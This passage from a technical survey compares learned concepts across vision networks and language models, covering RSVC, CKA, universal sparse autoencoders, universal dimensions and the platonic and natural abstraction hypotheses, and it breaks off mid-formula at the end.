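A simpler method is to factorise both networks' activations and look for pairs of concepts whose coefficients correlate. But one network's factorisation might combine a dog's ears and snout in a single concept while the other's separates them. If ears and snouts vary independently and equally, the combined concept correlates at only 0.71 with each part, although adding the two parts would reproduce it exactly. Regression avoids this problem because it can use all of network 2's activations, including whatever that network's factorisation left out. Kondapaneni and colleagues confirmed that matching usually gives lower scores than regression.

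Matching takes much less computation, however, so it was used to compare many layers at once. In all the pairs of networks studied, concepts were most similar in the early layers. Similarity declined with depth, then rose slightly near the output.

#### The same-network baseline

Even network 1's own activations don't predict its concept coefficients perfectly in the regression. Kondapaneni and colleagues attribute this to information lost in the factorisation. But if the coefficients could be negative, fitting them by least squares would make them an exact linear function of the activations, even if the reconstruction were poor. The ban on negative values and the lasso penalty are therefore more likely causes.

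RSVC measures this limit with a baseline that predicts U₁ from A₁. A score of 0.6 between networks is much stronger evidence of a difference if the baseline for that concept is 0.95 than if it is 0.65. In the experiments, the baseline scores were much higher than the scores between networks, so most of the gap comes from differences between the networks. Some important concepts in the ViTs were hard to predict even from the network's own activations, so a low score between networks is poor evidence of a difference for those concepts.

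### A pink square

Kondapaneni and colleagues first tested RSVC on two ResNet-18s that they had trained to differ in a known way. Both learned to classify photographs of North American birds from the NABirds dataset, some with a small pink square added at a random position. For one network, the square appeared on 70 per cent of the photographs of common eiders, a sea duck, so it helped to identify them. For the other, it appeared on half the photographs of every species, so it didn't help to identify any of them.

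For the comparison, the researchers put the square on every eider photograph. Only some of the patches from each photograph contained it, so a regression could not succeed by recognising eiders alone. The factorisation found a concept for the square in the network that had learned to use it. The other network's score for this concept was close to zero, and its predictions were too low for patches with the square and too high for background patches. Its scores were high for two other concepts, the eider's black-and-white plumage and the water behind it.

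This is good evidence that a low score can identify a specific difference between two networks. Both networks received the same pink pixels, so the score reflects what information remained in the second network's last layers rather than what was in the images. But this was an easy case, because training favored discarding the concept altogether in one network. Two ordinary networks are more likely to represent the same concept to different degrees.

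### Four pairs of networks

Kondapaneni and colleagues then compared the penultimate layers of four pairs of networks:

| Pair | Test images | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 70.6% and 79.8% |
| ViT-S and ViT-L (a small and a large vision transformer) | ImageNet | 81.3% and 85.8% |
| ResNet-50 and ViT-S | ImageNet | 79.8% and 81.3% |
| DINO and MAE | NABirds | 71.2% and 71.2% |

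DINO and MAE are vision transformers of the same size that were first trained without labels, by different methods, and then fine-tuned on the birds. MAE learned by filling in hidden parts of images. The ResNet-50 and the ViT-S differ in more than architecture. Judging by the names of the model files, both ViTs were first trained on a larger version of ImageNet.

The researchers also used concept integrated gradients to measure each concept's importance to the network it came from. This method gradually raises all the coefficients from zero to their actual values, averages the gradient of the output with respect to each coefficient along the way, and multiplies that average by the coefficient's actual value. For example, if the "zebra" logit is 2 × grass + 6 × stripes and a patch has a coefficient of 1 for both concepts, the importance is 2 for grass and 6 for stripes.

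Most concepts had similarity scores above 0.6. In the ResNets, many low-scoring concepts were also unimportant. In every comparison except the one between DINO and MAE, the researchers also found some concepts with low or medium similarity that were important to the network that had them. They conclude that concepts of medium similarity and medium importance account for most of the differences between networks, and that a few important concepts are nearly unique to one network.

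#### The barbell

One of these rare concepts comes from the ResNet-50's "barbell" class. The patches with the largest coefficients show hands and arms lifting barbells, often with the uprights of a squat rack. The ViT-S could not predict this concept well.

RSVC displays three sets of patches: those with the highest actual coefficients, those whose coefficients the regression overestimates most, and those whose coefficients it underestimates most. The last two sets exclude the patches in the first. They are needed because the patches with the highest actual coefficients can also have the highest predicted ones, even when the score is low. Squared error penalises mistakes on large coefficients most, so the regression may predict those well and all the others badly.

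For the barbell concept, the predictions were too high for weight plates and gym equipment and too low for hands and people. Kondapaneni and colleagues suggest that the ViT-S doesn't represent hands lifting weights. It may represent hands and weights separately, which would make it hard to pick out patches that show both with a weighted sum. The ViT-S is slightly more accurate on ImageNet overall, so lacking this concept isn't necessarily a fault.

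Other examples are similar. The ViT-S had a concept for strawberries mixed with other fruit that could hardly be predicted from the ResNet-50. DINO had a concept for the bluejay's tail, but the predictions from MAE were too low for tails and too high for seemingly random patches.

The researchers also had GPT-4o describe the top patches and the overpredicted ones for six concepts, including the barbell. Its descriptions broadly agreed with theirs, and it described the two sets as different in meaning for all six. But they had instructed it to describe a difference, so it might have described one between any two sets of pictures. Showing it two sets from the same concept would have been a useful control.

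### The replacement test

A low correlation might come from errors on images where the concept hardly matters to the output. To check this, Kondapaneni and colleagues replaced one column of U₁ with the coefficients predicted from network 2, multiplied the result by W₁ to rebuild the activations, and ran the rest of network 1. They compared this output with the output when network 1's own regression supplied the column.

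Suppose the "zebra" logit is again 2 × grass + 6 × stripes, and network 1's own regression predicts 1 for both concepts in some patch. If network 2 predicts 0.5 for stripes, substituting that value for network 1's coefficient lowers the logit from 8 to 5. The same error for grass lowers it only to 7.

The researchers measured three effects: the distance between the two sets of rebuilt activations, the KL divergence between the two outputs (how much their class probabilities differ), and the share of patches that got the same label both times. As similarity fell relative to the baseline, the activations moved further apart. The output also changed more for important concepts, but hardly changed for unimportant ones, even when the column was badly predicted. Labels changed more often when a concept was both important and poorly predicted.

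The result for activations follows almost directly from arithmetic, since the two versions differ only by the prediction error times the concept's vector. The results for outputs and labels are more informative, because they show that a low score for an important concept reflects an error that would change network 1's decisions. However, the test runs only network 1, so it can't show whether network 2 uses the concept, even when the predictions are perfect.

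For DINO and MAE, small drops in similarity changed the output about as much as larger drops did for the other pairs. A fixed threshold, such as treating every concept above 0.8 as shared, would therefore mean different things for different networks. Kondapaneni and colleagues could not tell whether the bird images or the earlier training caused this difference.

### Changing the seed and the data

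A comparison between networks also needs a sense of how much scores vary when nothing important has changed. Kondapaneni and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on NABirds and compared it with four others of the same architecture:

- A network trained with a different random seed had highly similar concepts.
- A network trained without the 169 classes of waterbirds had only slightly more dissimilar concepts. Its accuracy on all the birds was 25 per cent after the researchers retrained its output layer, compared with 34 per cent for the original.
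- A network trained on both birds and Stanford Cars, a collection of car photographs, had many more dissimilar concepts.
- A network trained on ImageNet and then fine-tuned on the birds had the most.

The result for waterbirds is surprising because the network's concepts hardly changed even though it became much less accurate. Perhaps the features it had learned from other birds were nearly enough for ducks and gulls, or perhaps 10 concepts per class are too few to capture the fine distinctions the network had lost.

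The network trained on cars had concepts that the original network could not predict, including a racing stripe on a Ford Mustang and features common to Mercedes cars. The original network's concepts for cars seemed to depend mostly on colour. These examples make sense, but the researchers chose them partly because they were easy to interpret. The original network also had concepts that the other couldn't predict, such as a vague one for sandy textures, so adding cars changed or removed some concepts as well as adding new ones.

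The researchers varied the seed used to fine-tune DINO and MAE. The average similarity between DINO and MAE was 0.80 with either seed, while two copies of DINO fine-tuned with different seeds averaged 0.89. The method of training without labels therefore made more difference than the fine-tuning seed. But both copies of DINO started from the same trained weights. Two DINO networks trained separately from scratch might be less similar, and without that comparison we can't say how much of the gap between DINO and MAE is due to their training methods.

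### When the score is misleading

The score measures how well a weighted sum of network 2's activations follows a concept in one class of images. It does not always show whether network 2 has the concept.

#### A few strong images can dominate

Suppose the actual coefficients of six patches are 12, 10, 3, 2, 1 and 0, and the predictions are 12, 10, 0, 1, 2 and 3. The predictions are exact for the two strongest patches and reverse the order of the other four. The Pearson correlation is still 0.92, but the Spearman correlation, which uses only the ranks, is 0.43. Kondapaneni and colleagues computed both and found them very similar throughout, so cases this extreme were probably uncommon in their data, but it is worth comparing the two correlations in new data.

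#### The concept may be present in a form the regression can't read

Suppose network 2 has one neuron for hands and one for barbells. Each is on for half of the patches and off for the rest, independently of the other. The best linear prediction of "hands and a barbell together" has a correlation of 0.82 with the truth. The correlation is zero for "exactly one of the two", even though the two neurons completely determine the answer. The score is therefore only a lower bound on how well network 2's neurons determine a concept, and so is the accuracy of a CAV. An analyst could also fit a small non-linear network, but that network might compute the concept itself instead of finding it in network 2.

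The lasso penalty can also make the regression miss a concept that is an exact linear function of the neurons. If neurons are uncorrelated, the formula above gives a weight of zero to every neuron whose correlation with the concept is below λ/2, or 0.05. A concept spread evenly over 500 such neurons has a correlation of only 0.045 with each of them, so lasso would set all the weights to zero, while least squares would predict the concept perfectly. Rotated axes can cause this problem, as they can for lasso maps between networks. Repeating the analysis with ridge regression would show whether a low score depends on the penalty. Kondapaneni and colleagues varied λ and found that a stronger penalty lowered the scores.

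#### A different concept may stand in for the missing one

Like any probe, the regression may rely on a feature that accompanies the concept. If hands and barbells each appear in half of the patches, and are both present or both absent in 90 per cent of them, a regression on a network that represents only barbells will predict hands with a correlation of 0.8.

A similar substitution occurred with a ResNet-50 concept for volleyball players in action near the net. The regression predicted it from ResNet-18 neurons that responded to balls in the air, athletes in indoor gyms and close-ups of nets. As a result, the predictions were too high for pictures of nets alone. An analyst can look for such errors by collecting images that show one feature without the other, such as hands without barbells. Cutting images into patches already separates the features to some extent.

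#### The two directions can disagree

Suppose network 1 represents both the colour and the shape of a bird's wing, and network 2 represents only the shape. Network 1 can then predict all of network 2's concepts, but network 2 cannot predict network 1's colour concept. This asymmetry shows which network lacks a concept. However, each direction has a different list of concepts to predict, so a difference in the average scores may arise because one factorisation produced concepts that are harder to predict.

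#### Limits of the factorisation

Kondapaneni and colleagues note that the reconstruction error differs between networks, which may explain some patterns in their scores. When they raised the number of concepts from 10 to 20, the number of dissimilar concepts grew disproportionately. They studied only image networks, though they see no obstacle to applying the method to language models. They also point out that networks trained on the same or similar data are hard to compare, although such comparisons are the most useful.

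In a follow-up, *Representational Difference Explanations*, Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona (2025) criticise extracting concepts separately from each network, as RSVC does, because the resulting concepts partly overlap and are hard to interpret. They compared two versions of a small network that recognises the digits 3, 5 and 8, one with 94 per cent accuracy and a later one with 98 per cent. Factorising each version and showing the top images gave practically the same explanation for both. The versions differed on awkwardly written digits, which had small coefficients and so never appeared among the top images.

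A new method, RDX, looks for groups of images that are close together in one network's activation space and far apart in the other's. In the digit experiment, it found styles of 3, 5 and 8 that the weaker version confused. This result is a good argument against relying on top images, but the experiment did not test RSVC's display of prediction errors, which might have revealed the same digits. RDX also defines a concept as a small set of similar images, so it can't easily express a graded property such as roundness.

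### Comparison with a single overall number

Most methods for comparing networks give one number for a whole layer. A common one is linear CKA (centred kernel alignment), which starts from a table for each network containing the dot product of the activations for every pair of inputs, after subtracting each neuron's mean. CKA is the cosine similarity between the two tables, so it runs from 0 to 1. If X and Y are the two centred matrices of activations, with one row per input,

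CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries.

CKA is better than linear regression at matching layers between networks. In *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) trained ten copies of a 10-layer network with different starting weights. For each layer in one copy, they looked for the most similar layer in another. CKA picked the corresponding layer 99.3 per cent of the time, while the R-squared of a linear regression did so only 45.4 per cent of the time. The best regression fit may therefore be a poor guide to which layers to compare.

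Rotating and stretching activations also affect the two methods differently. Rotating a network's activations doesn't change CKA, but stretching some neurons more than others does. In the earlier example where network B's activations are (2a₁, a₂/2), CKA is 0.75 if A's two activations are uncorrelated and have equal variance, even though a linear map predicts B perfectly. RSVC rescales every neuron of the predicting network before the regression, so stretching those neurons doesn't change the predictions, but rotating their activations can, because of the lasso penalty.

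Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024), in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, show how CKA relates to scores for individual concepts. For any target (a list with one number per input), one can fit a linear readout in each network. CKA measures how well the two readouts agree on average over random targets. RSVC instead tests particular targets, the columns of U₁.

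Like the R-squared of a linear map, this average can be high even when one network lacks a concept that the other has. Suppose both networks share a pattern with a variance of 9, and each also has its own pattern with a variance of 1, unrelated to anything in the other network. CKA is then 81/82, or 0.99. If network 1's own pattern is the pink square, RSVC gives that concept a score of zero.

CKA has other known weaknesses. According to the survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), moving the activations for a single input can reduce the CKA of two otherwise identical networks almost to zero. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) describes the opposite error: CKA approaches 1 even for random, unrelated activations when there are many more neurons than inputs. A debiased version corrects this. Gröger, Wen and Brbić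 found in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) that wider and deeper networks can have higher similarity scores just because of their size. RSVC is less prone to such inflation because it scores predictions on held-out images, where an overfitted regression does badly.

Both methods may miss differences in how two networks divide the work among their neurons. In *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues (2026) trained some digit classifiers normally and others with an added objective that made neurons specialise in single digits. Both kinds had an average CKA similarity of 0.976 to the ordinary networks, although the specialised networks were less accurate on heavily blurred digits (28 per cent, compared with 32 per cent for the ordinary ones). RSVC might also miss the difference, since a regression can recover the same information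 from specialised neurons or from neurons that respond to several digits.

CKA is suited to comparing whole layers, such as finding which layer of a ViT is most like a given layer of a ResNet. It needs no factorisation and only one pass of the inputs through each network. RSVC identifies which concepts differ, but it takes longer. Comparing ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 on all 1,000 ImageNet classes took about 20 hours on one graphics card, and measuring importance took more than half of that time. An analyst with limited time could use CKA to choose the layers, then run RSVC only on the classes where the two networks make different mistakes.

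## Which concepts vision networks share across architectures and training regimes

When RSVC finds a concept in a ResNet-50 that a ViT lacks, the cause could be the architecture, the training objective, the data or the random seed. Comparing larger or better-matched groups of networks can help separate these causes. The concepts in this section are either properties that a person has named, such as "legs", or patterns that recur in the activations. Researchers also mean different things by "shared".

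### Four meanings of "shared"

- **The same examples are separable.** In each network, a linear classifier can tell striped photographs from plain ones. Refitting a CAV in each network tests this.
- **The same inputs rank alike.** Each network has a vector for stripes, and photographs that score high on one also score high on the other.
- **The same inputs form groups.** Photographs whose activations are close together in one network are also close together in the other.
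- **One network's activations predict the concept in the other.** RSVC uses this meaning.

Suppose two networks each have one neuron for stripes and one for brightness, but on different scales.

| Photograph | Network 1 (stripes, brightness) | Network 2 (stripes, brightness) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain, dark | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Plain, bright | (0, 10) | (0, 1) |
| Striped, dark | (1, 0) | (10, 0) |
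| Striped, bright | (1, 10) | (10, 1) |

Multiplying one of network 1's two activations by 10 and the other by 1/10 gives network 2's activations exactly, so each network's activations can be predicted perfectly from the other's. The striped photographs can also be separated from the plain ones in both networks. But sorting the photographs into two clusters separates dark from bright in network 1 and plain from striped in network 2.

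The Rand index measures agreement between two groupings as the share of pairs that are together in both or apart in both. Only two of the six pairs here qualify, so the index is 0.33. This disagreement matters to an analyst who wants to know which photographs each network represents as similar, but not to one who wants to transfer a stripe probe.

### Three object detectors

In 2023, Mikriukov and colleagues compared three convolutional networks that locate objects in photographs: YOLOv5, SSD and a version of R-CNN. The networks had different architectures but were all trained on COCO, a collection of photographs of everyday scenes.

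The researchers factorised the activations of several layers and turned each concept into a mask showing where it appeared in an image. They then measured how much the masks from different networks overlapped. On portraits of celebrities, with five concepts per layer, the concepts in the best-matched layers corresponded one to one: hair, upper face, lower face, neck and background. On more varied photographs of people, with ten concepts per layer, the concepts for legs, heads and background matched clearly, but some others had no counterpart or no clear meaning.

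Portraits make this test easy because hair is nearly always above the neck, so masks from two networks can overlap even if one of them partly reflects position in the image. The researchers also picked the best-matched layers by inspecting the results and did not compare the scores with those of untrained networks.

In a second experiment, they fitted CAVs in each network and checked whether the same test images scored high on both. Agreement was greatest between layers at a similar relative depth, such as halfway through each network. The R-CNN was a partial exception, because its early and middle layers both matched the same layers in the other networks. Relative depth is therefore a reasonable first guess when pairing layers, but it can miss a second match.

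The researchers took the example patches for these CAVs from concepts they had found in YOLOv5. The experiment could therefore show that the other networks had YOLOv5's concepts, but could not reveal concepts that YOLOv5 lacked.

### Four vision transformers

Vielhaben and colleagues kept the architecture fixed and compared four vision transformers with different training. One had learned to classify ImageNet images from labels. The others were CLIP, which learned from captioned pictures, and DINO and MAE, which learned from ImageNet without labels. Their method uses the third meaning of "shared":

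1. Record a layer's activations for patches from a quarter of the ImageNet training images, and compress them to fewer dimensions with UMAP, an algorithm that tries to keep neighbouring points together.
2. Find dense clusters of any shape, and give each patch a degree of membership in each cluster. Each cluster is a concept.
3. For every pair of patches, measure how similar their memberships are in each network. The alignment score is 1 minus the average difference between the two networks. If every patch belongs fully to one cluster, this is the Rand index.
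4. Repeat the comparison for one concept from each network at a time, to see which concepts have close counterparts.

In every pair of networks, the early layers were more alike than the late ones. DINO and MAE were more similar to each other than to CLIP or the supervised network. Halfway through the networks, DINO and MAE both had concepts for blur and zebra stripes, but the concepts for a vertical texture and for a group of fountain-like and foggy patches had no close counterparts.

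In the last layers of CLIP, DINO and MAE, concepts for related things were close together. Concepts for dogs formed a distinct region in all three, and DINO and MAE also grouped necks, shoulders and legs. The supervised network's concepts were much less organised. Vielhaben and colleagues conclude that more supervision tends to reduce semantic organisation. They suggest that pushing similar concepts apart may help a classifier avoid confusing them, but could make its activations less useful for other tasks.

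This may be right, but the evidence is limited. Only one network represented each kind of training, and the judgement about organisation came mainly from looking at maps of the concepts. The supervised network was also the hardest to analyse because, from layer eight onwards, UMAP distorted its distances much more and its clusters were less consistent between runs. Some of its apparent disorder could therefore come from the method.

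The alignment scores also need a baseline. If we randomly sorted patches into 100 equal groups twice, about 98 per cent of pairs would be in different groups both times, giving a Rand index of 0.98. A high score alone therefore does not show that two networks have similar concepts.

### One dictionary for three networks

Finding concepts separately in each network and then matching them can produce different dictionaries even when the networks don't differ. In *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025) instead trained one sparse autoencoder on three networks at once: DINOv2, SigLIP (which, like CLIP, learned from images and text) and a ViT trained with supervision on ImageNet.

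Each training step picks one network i at random and computes a single set of concept coefficients, U, from its activations. It then uses U to reconstruct the activations of all three networks, each with its own concept vectors W_j, and reduces the total error

Σ_j ‖A_j − UW_j‖

If training succeeds, each concept has a different vector in each network but the same coefficient for a given patch. The researchers used 6,144 concepts. Reconstruction worked best within a single network, but R-squared was also positive for every pair of different networks, so the coefficients carried some shared information.

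#### How many concepts were common

A concept "fires" when its coefficient exceeds a threshold. Thasarathan and colleagues first used an entropy score to measure how evenly each concept's firings were spread across the three networks. The score is 1 if a concept fires 100 times in each network, 0.63 if it fires 150 times in each of two networks and never in the third, and 0 if it fires in only one. More than 1,000 concepts scored close to 1. A second group scored around 0.6, which suggests they fired mainly in two networks. Few scored below 0.2.

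A concept can be spread evenly across the networks yet fire on different patches in each, such as 100 dogs in one network and 100 cars in another. The researchers therefore also counted how often a concept fired in all three networks on the same patch. For roughly the 100 most important concepts, this happened in 50 to 80 per cent of cases. The proportion was lower for DINOv2 (27 per cent) than for the ViT (33 per cent) or SigLIP (34 per cent).

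Concepts that often fired in all three networks together also contributed more to the reconstruction, with a correlation of 0.63. Part of this correlation is automatic, because the measure of contribution uses a concept's average coefficient. A concept that fires often tends to have a higher average and more chances to fire in all three networks.

The shared concepts included the colour yellow, thin wiry objects, bolts, dogs' faces and groups of animal faces. This range is good evidence that networks can share more than edges and colours.

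#### Concepts that fired in only one network

Some concepts fired almost only in DINOv2, in response to lines converging towards a vanishing point, scenes tilted left or right, and the top faces of box-shaped objects. SigLIP had concepts that fired both for a thing and for text referring to it. These differences fit the networks' training, since DINOv2 learned to match different views of an image and SigLIP learned from text. But the three networks differ in several ways, so the comparison can't establish the cause.

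The method probably undercounts unique concepts. Training rewards coefficients that help reconstruct all three networks, and a concept that only DINOv2 represents helps little when the coefficients come from SigLIP.

Thasarathan and colleagues also compared the joint dictionary with autoencoders trained on each network alone. Only 38 per cent of the concepts had a match (cosine similarity above 0.5) for the ViT, 26 per cent for DINOv2 and 23 per cent for SigLIP. They infer that joint training can find concepts that separate training misses. However, autoencoders trained on the same network with different seeds also differ in many of their features, so we would need to know how much they overlap here before attributing the difference to joint training.

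### Dimensions that recur in many networks

We can't tell from only two or three networks whether a concept they share is common to vision networks in general. Chen and Bonner (2025), in *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, measured how widely networks share each of more than 200,000 dimensions. Each dimension is a principal component of a layer's activations, so it may not correspond to anything a person could name.

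For each dimension, they used ridge regression to predict its values from another network's activations, and measured the correlation on held-out images. They repeated this with every other network in the group and took the median as the dimension's universality. If four networks predict a dimension with correlations of 0.9, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.1, its universality is 0.8. The images were 872 photographs that eight people had viewed in a brain scanner, so the researchers could also test how well each person's brain activity predicted the dimension.

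One study compared three groups of trained networks. The first contained 20 ResNet-18s that differed only in their random seeds. The second contained 19 networks with different architectures, all trained to classify ImageNet. The third contained nine ResNet-50s trained on different tasks, such as recognising rotations or solving jigsaw puzzles. In all three groups, most dimensions had universality near zero and a few were close to 1.

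The networks may still have a lot in common, because the researchers counted every principal component equally, including those along which activations barely vary. Components with high variance tended to be more universal, so the shared dimensions probably account for a much larger fraction of the activations than of the components.

#### What the recurring dimensions represent

Chen and Bonner examined the 100 most universal dimensions in the second-to-last layer of the networks trained on different tasks. Together, these dimensions grouped images of people, sports, animals and food. Similarities between images along these dimensions had a correlation of 0.37 with similarities between their captions. For the 100 least universal dimensions, the correlation was zero.

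The more universal dimensions were also easier to predict from brain activity. The rank correlation between universality and predictability from the brain was 0.61 for networks with different seeds, 0.65 for different architectures and 0.68 for different tasks. These correlations fell to between 0.29 and 0.40 when the researchers controlled for the order of the components. Keeping only a network's five most universal dimensions did not make its pattern of similarities between images less like the brain's, and on average made it slightly more like the brain's.

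Twenty ResNet-18s with random weights served as a control. They also had universal dimensions, because the same photographs produce some of the same patterns in any set of random filters. The rank correlation between universality and brain scores was even higher in these networks, at 0.84. But the brain scores were much lower than in trained networks, and the dimensions mostly reflected simple properties such as gradual changes in brightness. The higher brain scores in trained networks and the link to captions are therefore better evidence for learning than the correlation between universality and brain scores.

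#### A survey of 162 networks

Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, asked whether people could name the dimensions that recur across networks. They ran 22,248 photographs of objects through 162 vision networks. For each network, they tabulated how similar its activations were for every pair of photographs, then factorised the table into 50 non-negative dimensions. Each dimension gives every photograph a weight, so the researchers could compare dimensions between networks directly.

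They matched the dimensions of each pair of networks one to one, then averaged each dimension's similarity to its matches, correcting for chance. The highest score was 0.54, while repeated factorisations of the same network typically reached 0.84. Even the most universal dimensions were therefore far from identical across networks.

People then looked at the top 64 photographs for each of 1,059 of the dimensions and judged whether the photographs shared a meaning or an appearance. They found nothing in common for 78 per cent of the low-universality dimensions and 4 per cent of the high-universality ones. Of the high-universality dimensions, 80 per cent grouped photographs by meaning, alone or together with appearance.

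This is the clearest evidence that people can usually interpret widely shared patterns. But the dimensions specific to one network accounted for about as much of its similarity table as the universal ones did. An explanation limited to the nameable, shared concepts would therefore leave out much of what distinguishes photographs within the network.

### Separating architecture, objective, data and seed

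Few studies change only one factor. The main comparisons that come close are these:

| What varies | Networks | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Seed | 20 ResNet-18s (Chen and Bonner) | A few universal dimensions, many specific to one network |
| Architecture | 19 ImageNet classifiers (Chen and Bonner) | Similar pattern |
| Architecture | 64 ImageNet classifiers (Mahner and colleagues) | No significant difference in average universality |
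| Objective | 9 ResNet-50s (Chen and Bonner) | Similar pattern to seeds |
| Objective | 23 ResNet-50s trained on the same images (Mahner and colleagues) | Large differences, with recognising objects and scenes highest |
| Data | 12 networks trained on ImageNet or a larger version (Mahner and colleagues) | No significant difference |
| Data | 4 networks trained on different kinds of image (Mahner and colleagues) | 0.06 for faces alone, 0.10 to 0.11 for varied objects |

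The comparison of object detectors also comes close to varying only the architecture, though the detectors differ in overall design too. Among the four vision transformers, the supervised network, DINO and MAE had the same architecture and training images. CLIP differed from them in both training images and objective.

Mahner and colleagues conclude that no single factor accounts for universality. The two large comparisons support this for architecture, but the conclusion seems too strong for objectives and data. Among the 23 ResNet-50s, the training task explained about 60 per cent of the variation in average universality. All 23 had learned from a narrow set of images, and the averages for the different kinds of task were only 0.05 to 0.12, compared with a median of 0.22 for all 162 networks.

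Some of the comparisons without a significant difference also included few networks. Contrastive training mostly teaches a network to give different versions of an image similar activations. Among ten self-supervised ResNet-50s, the networks trained this way scored 1.76 standard deviations higher. With so few networks, the difference was not significant after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.065), but this is weak evidence that the objective makes no difference.

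An average can also hide differences in individual concepts. Two networks could each average 0.22 even if the first shared its animal dimensions with the rest and the second shared its food dimensions. To find out which concepts a change of objective adds or removes, researchers need to compare networks concept by concept, as in RSVC or the study of four vision transformers, and to train several seeds for each objective. The chess networks had similar concepts at similar stages of training with two seeds, but the many dimensions specific to a single ResNet-18 show that the seed alone can make two networks differ.

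### The platonic representation hypothesis

Some researchers think these similarities reflect a general tendency. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) propose that neural networks with different objectives, data and modalities (such as images and text) "are converging to a shared statistical model of reality in their representation spaces". Reality here means the joint distribution of the events in the world that produce the data. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners know objects only by their shadows. The shadows correspond to data such as pictures and captions.

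They give three reasons to expect convergence. First, training a network on more tasks leaves fewer representations that are good enough for all of them. Second, larger networks can represent more functions, so they are more likely to find the same best solution if one exists. Third, deep networks tend to find simple solutions, and the researchers expect this bias to be stronger in larger networks, which would narrow the options further.

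Huh and colleagues measured the similarity of two networks by finding each input's nearest neighbours in both and calculating the share they had in common. If three of the ten nearest neighbours are the same, the score for that input is 0.3. Among 78 vision networks, those that performed well on a wide range of tasks were more similar to one another than the weaker ones. They also compared image networks with language models, using pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. Language models that were better at predicting text had neighbours more like those in the image networks. This is stronger evidence of shared representations than similarity between image networks, because a language model has never processed an image.

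#### Convergence or network size?

Gröger and colleagues make the most important empirical objection, arguing that part of the apparent convergence arises because measures such as CKA are inflated in wide networks. Researchers also often compare every layer of one network with every layer of another and report the highest score, which favours deeper networks because they provide more pairs.

To correct for this, they shuffled the inputs of one network so that pictures no longer matched their captions, and recalculated the score many times. If t is the level that 95 per cent of the shuffled scores fall below, the corrected score is

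(raw score − t) / (1 − t)

or zero if the raw score is below t. With a raw score of 0.5 and t = 0.4, the corrected score is only 0.17. When the reported score was the best of many layer pairs, they repeated the whole search for every shuffle.

Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of language and image networks. The correlation between CKA and the ranking of the language models by ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, and they found no systematic increase in CKA with model size. For shared nearest neighbours, the correlation stayed near 0.85. They therefore propose a weaker "Aristotelian" hypothesis that networks converge on which inputs are neighbours, but not on the distances between inputs or their overall arrangement.

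This correction supports the third meaning of "shared" more than the fourth. Two networks can both place zebras close to horses and still arrange animals, vehicles and food so differently that no linear map between the networks fits well. The hypothesis therefore does not guarantee that a concept vector will transfer.

The survey of 162 networks also does not show the expected trend within vision. Average universality had almost no correlation with accuracy on ImageNet (−0.04) or with the number of parameters (0.08). This result does not directly contradict the one for 78 networks, because ImageNet accuracy is a narrower measure of ability than performance on many tasks. But it suggests that the trend depends on how researchers measure ability and similarity.

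#### Is the shared model a model of reality?

Agreement between networks would not by itself show that they represent reality. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) objects that the statistical model of reality Huh and colleagues describe isn't a representation, so representations can't converge to it. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises the concern that some of the alignment may come from spurious correlations. For example, if cows nearly always appear on grass in both pictures and captions, two networks could agree perfectly while both confuse cows with grass.

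Huh and colleagues acknowledge that different kinds of data can carry different information. Touch reveals an object's shape but not its colour, so a network trained only on touch could not converge fully with one trained on photographs.

### The natural abstraction hypothesis

The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth proposed a related hypothesis about individual concepts. The natural abstraction hypothesis makes three claims:

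- For most physical systems, the information that matters far away from the system fits into a summary much smaller than a full description. The temperature and pressure of a gas, for example, summarise the motion of a vast number of molecules.
- These summaries are the concepts that people use in everyday thought and language.
- Many different kinds of mind or learning system arrive at approximately the same summaries.

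Under this hypothesis, two networks could both have a concept for trees and differ in almost everything else. The platonic hypothesis requires whole activation spaces to become alike and their similarity to grow with scale.

The studies of recurring dimensions bear mainly on the second and third claims. Chen and Bonner found dimensions that recur across seeds, architectures and tasks and can also be predicted from brain activity. Mahner and colleagues report that people can usually interpret such dimensions. They also used the dimensions to predict which of three objects people would pick as the odd one out. On average, predictions from the more universal half of a network's dimensions were right 42 per cent of the time, compared with 37 per cent for the less universal half and 33 per cent for guessing. The difference between the halves is in the direction the hypothesis predicts, but it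 is small.

The main difficulty is that people chose nearly everything the networks had in common. People took the photographs, usually of things that interested them, and wrote the labels that many of the networks learned from. Mahner and colleagues acknowledge that their networks are biased towards tasks that people find useful. Their test images also came from 1,854 object categories that people have names for, which makes it easier to find dimensions that match human categories.

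The results for narrower training fit this objection. Of the tasks given to the ResNet-50s, removing noise from images produced the least universal dimensions and classifying objects produced the most universal. The network trained only on faces also had less in common with the others. However, a preliminary analysis by Chen and Bonner found some strongly shared dimensions among networks trained on separate collections of objects, scenes, faces and places. But people took all the photographs in those collections. Training networks without human labels, on footage from cameras that nobody aims, would better test whether the concepts come from the world or from the people who photographed it.

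## Carrying concepts between language models

Probes, steering vectors and sparse autoencoders normally work only on the language model that researchers built them for. Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps* that rebuilding these tools takes more work as developers release more models. Using a fitted map to carry the tools from one model to another could avoid that work. A concept here is again whatever a vector in a model's activations represents.

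### Two sizes of one model

Chen and colleagues transferred sparse autoencoders, probes and steering vectors between models of the same family. Transferring an autoencoder is appealing because one map moves all of its thousands of features. Chen and colleagues tested probes and steering vectors on different pairs of models, as Sadeghi and Becker note, so the results can't show which of the two transfers better.

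Bello, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, offer a reason why such transfers might work. They propose that if two models learn from the same data and split text into tokens in the same way, a linear map approximately converts one model's activations into the other's. They imagine a universal representation u(x) with more dimensions than either model has, of which each model keeps a different linear summary:

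h_S = P_S u(x) + b_S

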